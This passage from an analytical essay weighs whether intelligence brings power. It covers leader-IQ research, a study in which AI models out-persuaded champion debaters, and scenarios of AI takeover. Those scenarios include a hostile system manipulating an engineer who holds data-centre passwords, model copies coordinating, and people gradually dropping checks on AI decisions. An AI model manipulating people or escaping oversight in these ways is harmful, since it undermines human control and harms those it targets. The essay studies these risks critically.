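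Comparisons among leaders also suffer from range restriction, because leaders have already passed through several rounds of selection. For example, suppose intelligence and charm are unrelated among a party's members and matter equally for winning elections, and the party chooses as candidates the tenth of its members with the highest combined total. Intelligence correlates with the total at 0.71 among all members, but at only 0.38 among the candidates. The more intelligent candidates will also tend to be less charming, because members who lacked both traits were not chosen. Someone who studied only the candidates might wrongly conclude that intelligence makes people less charming.

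*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared all of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators with the country's entire population. The politicians were on average significantly more intelligent than the population, and better leaders. The difference remained after controlling for family background, so having successful parents can't explain it. Economic models had suggested instead that less competent people would be readier to enter politics, since they have less to lose by giving up other work. The study is good evidence that ability helps people into office, at least in Sweden. It is weaker evidence about extreme power, which few municipal politicians have.

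### Can a leader be too intelligent?

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Simonton proposed that leaders lose influence when they are too far above their group. He assumed that people follow someone more intelligent than themselves, but only if they can understand him, and that they stop understanding at a gap of about one standard deviation. Anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. If the leader is x standard deviations above the group's average, and Φ(x) is the share of the group below that point, then:

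influence = [Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)] − [1 − Φ(x)]

The first bracket is the share who can follow the leader, and the second is the share who can criticise him. For a leader of average intelligence, the difference is 34% − 50%, or −16%. At two standard deviations above average, it is 14% − 2%, or about 11%. It peaks at 19% when x = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the theory on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About eight subordinates, colleagues and superiors rated each manager anonymously. The researchers had intelligence scores for 171 of the managers. They estimated from the likely average IQ of the managers' subordinates that ratings should peak at an IQ of about 124. On eight of the ten scales for good leadership, ratings rose with intelligence and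 then fell, peaking on average at an IQ of about 120.

The fall is less certain than the rise. The paper reports a clear decline at IQs of 128 and above, but the managers' average was about 111. If their scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 scored that high. The researchers also fitted an equation with a squared term. The curve from such an equation can't level off without eventually turning down, so it could show a decline even if the benefit only stopped growing.

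The ratings also measure how leaders come across, not what they achieve. Antonakis and colleagues mention research in which more brilliant American presidents seemed to perform better in office, although the brightest had won by the narrowest margins. Selection like that in the party example could also produce those narrow margins, since a less popular candidate needs some other strength to get that far.

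A machine might not face this penalty. The peak in Simonton's theory depends on leaders speaking at their own level, because simplifying would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A language model can explain the same plan to a child and to an engineer in separate conversations, so neither has to hear the other's version.

### AI against champion debaters

Research on persuasion tests machines more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who each exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader without knowing which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on one of ten British policy issues, typically for about 14 minutes. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the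 researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included debaters from world championships, who could prepare in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. In the second experiment, some of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The researchers also slowed down some of the AI models and made them write shorter messages.

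| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| The debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The unrestricted AI shifted people's views by 13.9 points on average. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the groups of human persuaders. Professional canvassers, who had already held a median of about 10,000 conversations, did no better than the debaters and trailed the AI by 5.9 points.

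The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human speed. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. So the AI's advantage over experts seems to come from volume rather than better reasoning or a deeper understanding of people. Even at human speed, though, it matched some of the best debaters in the world. In *This House Debates AI*, independent raters judged that an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of its debates against experienced debaters.

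The chat software may have widened the gap, because it didn't let people paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. A campaign could let its staff do both.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p.

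### From a conversation to authority

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be chance. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

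The participants were also paid volunteers, and giving away a few pence is a small sacrifice. Authority requires people to repeatedly follow orders they dislike while rivals urge them not to. Soldiers obey an officer because they expect pay, fear punishment and assume that their comrades will too, and a good argument in a chat window gives people none of these reasons to obey.

Holding more conversations could make up for some of the fading. A thousand copies of a model could hold 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes in under two and a half hours, about as many as a canvasser in the study had held in a career. Finding a thousand people at a time who are willing to talk would probably be harder than arranging the computing. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. If both sides of a dispute use such models, some of the influence may go to the companies that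 make them, because they can decide what their models will argue for.

A hostile system might also target just a few useful people, such as an engineer who has the passwords to a data centre. An average change of opinion on British policy is weak evidence of whether that engineer would give in.

### People, chimpanzees and culture

One reply to Grace was that all people are nearly equal in ability compared with what a machine might reach. If so, a machine far above the human range might dominate people as people dominate chimpanzees, whatever the correlations among managers and politicians. Those correlations can't be extrapolated to such a machine, so they neither refute nor support this prediction, which rests on an analogy with a single case.

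The writer David Chapman, in *Better without AI*, doubts that intelligence explains even that case. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years people were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture rather than better brains. He argues that better brains almost certainly did not cause the growth in power since the industrial revolution either, and that the role of intelligence in science and technology is mostly unknown. Grace's Stone Age genius illustrates a similar idea, but Chapman's dates add to it, because if innate intelligence stayed roughly the same while power grew enormously, something else must have driven the growth.

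Chapman probably underrates early people, who had settled Australia and the Americas long before anyone farmed. Culture also depends on abilities that chimpanzees mostly lack. Human brains are about three times as heavy as theirs, and people evolved language and a habit of teaching one another. Chimpanzees had just as much time but never developed technology such as the steam engine. Most likely, intelligence made it possible for culture to accumulate, and culture then produced most of people's power.

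A language model starts with much of the written knowledge that humanity took thousands of years to collect. But its opponents can use that knowledge too, and they also have the tacit knowledge, the factories and the legal authority.

### Groups and copies

Patel thinks groups are a better guide than individuals to whether intelligence brings power. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly related to income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does. Patel attributes this to people in smarter societies saving more and cooperating better. He therefore expects that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, not that one AI system will outwit the world.

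The stronger correlation between ability and income among nations than among individuals is weaker evidence of a group benefit than it seems, because averaging strengthens correlations. Suppose ability correlates with income at 0.2 among individuals, everything else that affects income is personal luck, and a tenth of the variance in ability lies between groups. In groups of 10,000 people, the luck almost cancels out, and average ability correlates with average income at about 0.99, even without cooperation. Better evidence of a group benefit would be an extra IQ point raising income more when the whole nation gains it than when one person does. Even then, wealth would explain some of the link, because rich countries have more schooling, which raises test scores.

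Patel offers this to correct fears of a lone mastermind, but it is little comfort if an AI system can form a group by itself. One reader replied by imagining thousands of copies of a model that combined a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. Armies and companies are solid evidence that organised groups overpower individuals. The claim that copies of a model would work together as well as a good company still rests mostly on analogy, though copies can exchange information faster than people can.

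Elkus offers a counterexample to the idea that enough combined intelligence can manage a population. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American public health bodies had thousands of experts and a great deal of computing power but failed to persuade much of the public to wear masks. However, those bodies often disagreed and had to respect people's right to refuse. A system willing to bribe or threaten people would have more options.

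### Power that people hand over

A system could gain power without persuading or defeating anyone if people let it make decisions because it made them well. There is plenty of evidence that people will delegate to AI systems. Anthropic let Claude set the prices in its shop, and OpenAI's researchers hand their agents tasks that would take a person hours. But both companies could take the decisions back, as Anthropic did when it added required checks to the shop, which was losing money.

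So far there are only arguments about whether people could still take decisions back in an economy run largely by machines. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud compares people in such an economy to a useless head of state who doesn't understand the country. He expects the early years to look good for most people, because almost every service would become cheaper and better. He admits he has no decisive argument against people living on a small share of the income forever, but thinks they would be very vulnerable.

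This could happen without any visible collapse of government. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise predictions that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions. That criticism doesn't apply to Duvenaud's worry, because parliaments and company boards could keep meeting and approving whatever their AI systems recommended.

It is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because limits outside an AI system last only as long as people want to keep them. The bank in the earlier example might stop requiring the second signature after the model went a year without a mistake, and later stop requiring the first to save time. The model would then control the payments without having become any more intelligent.
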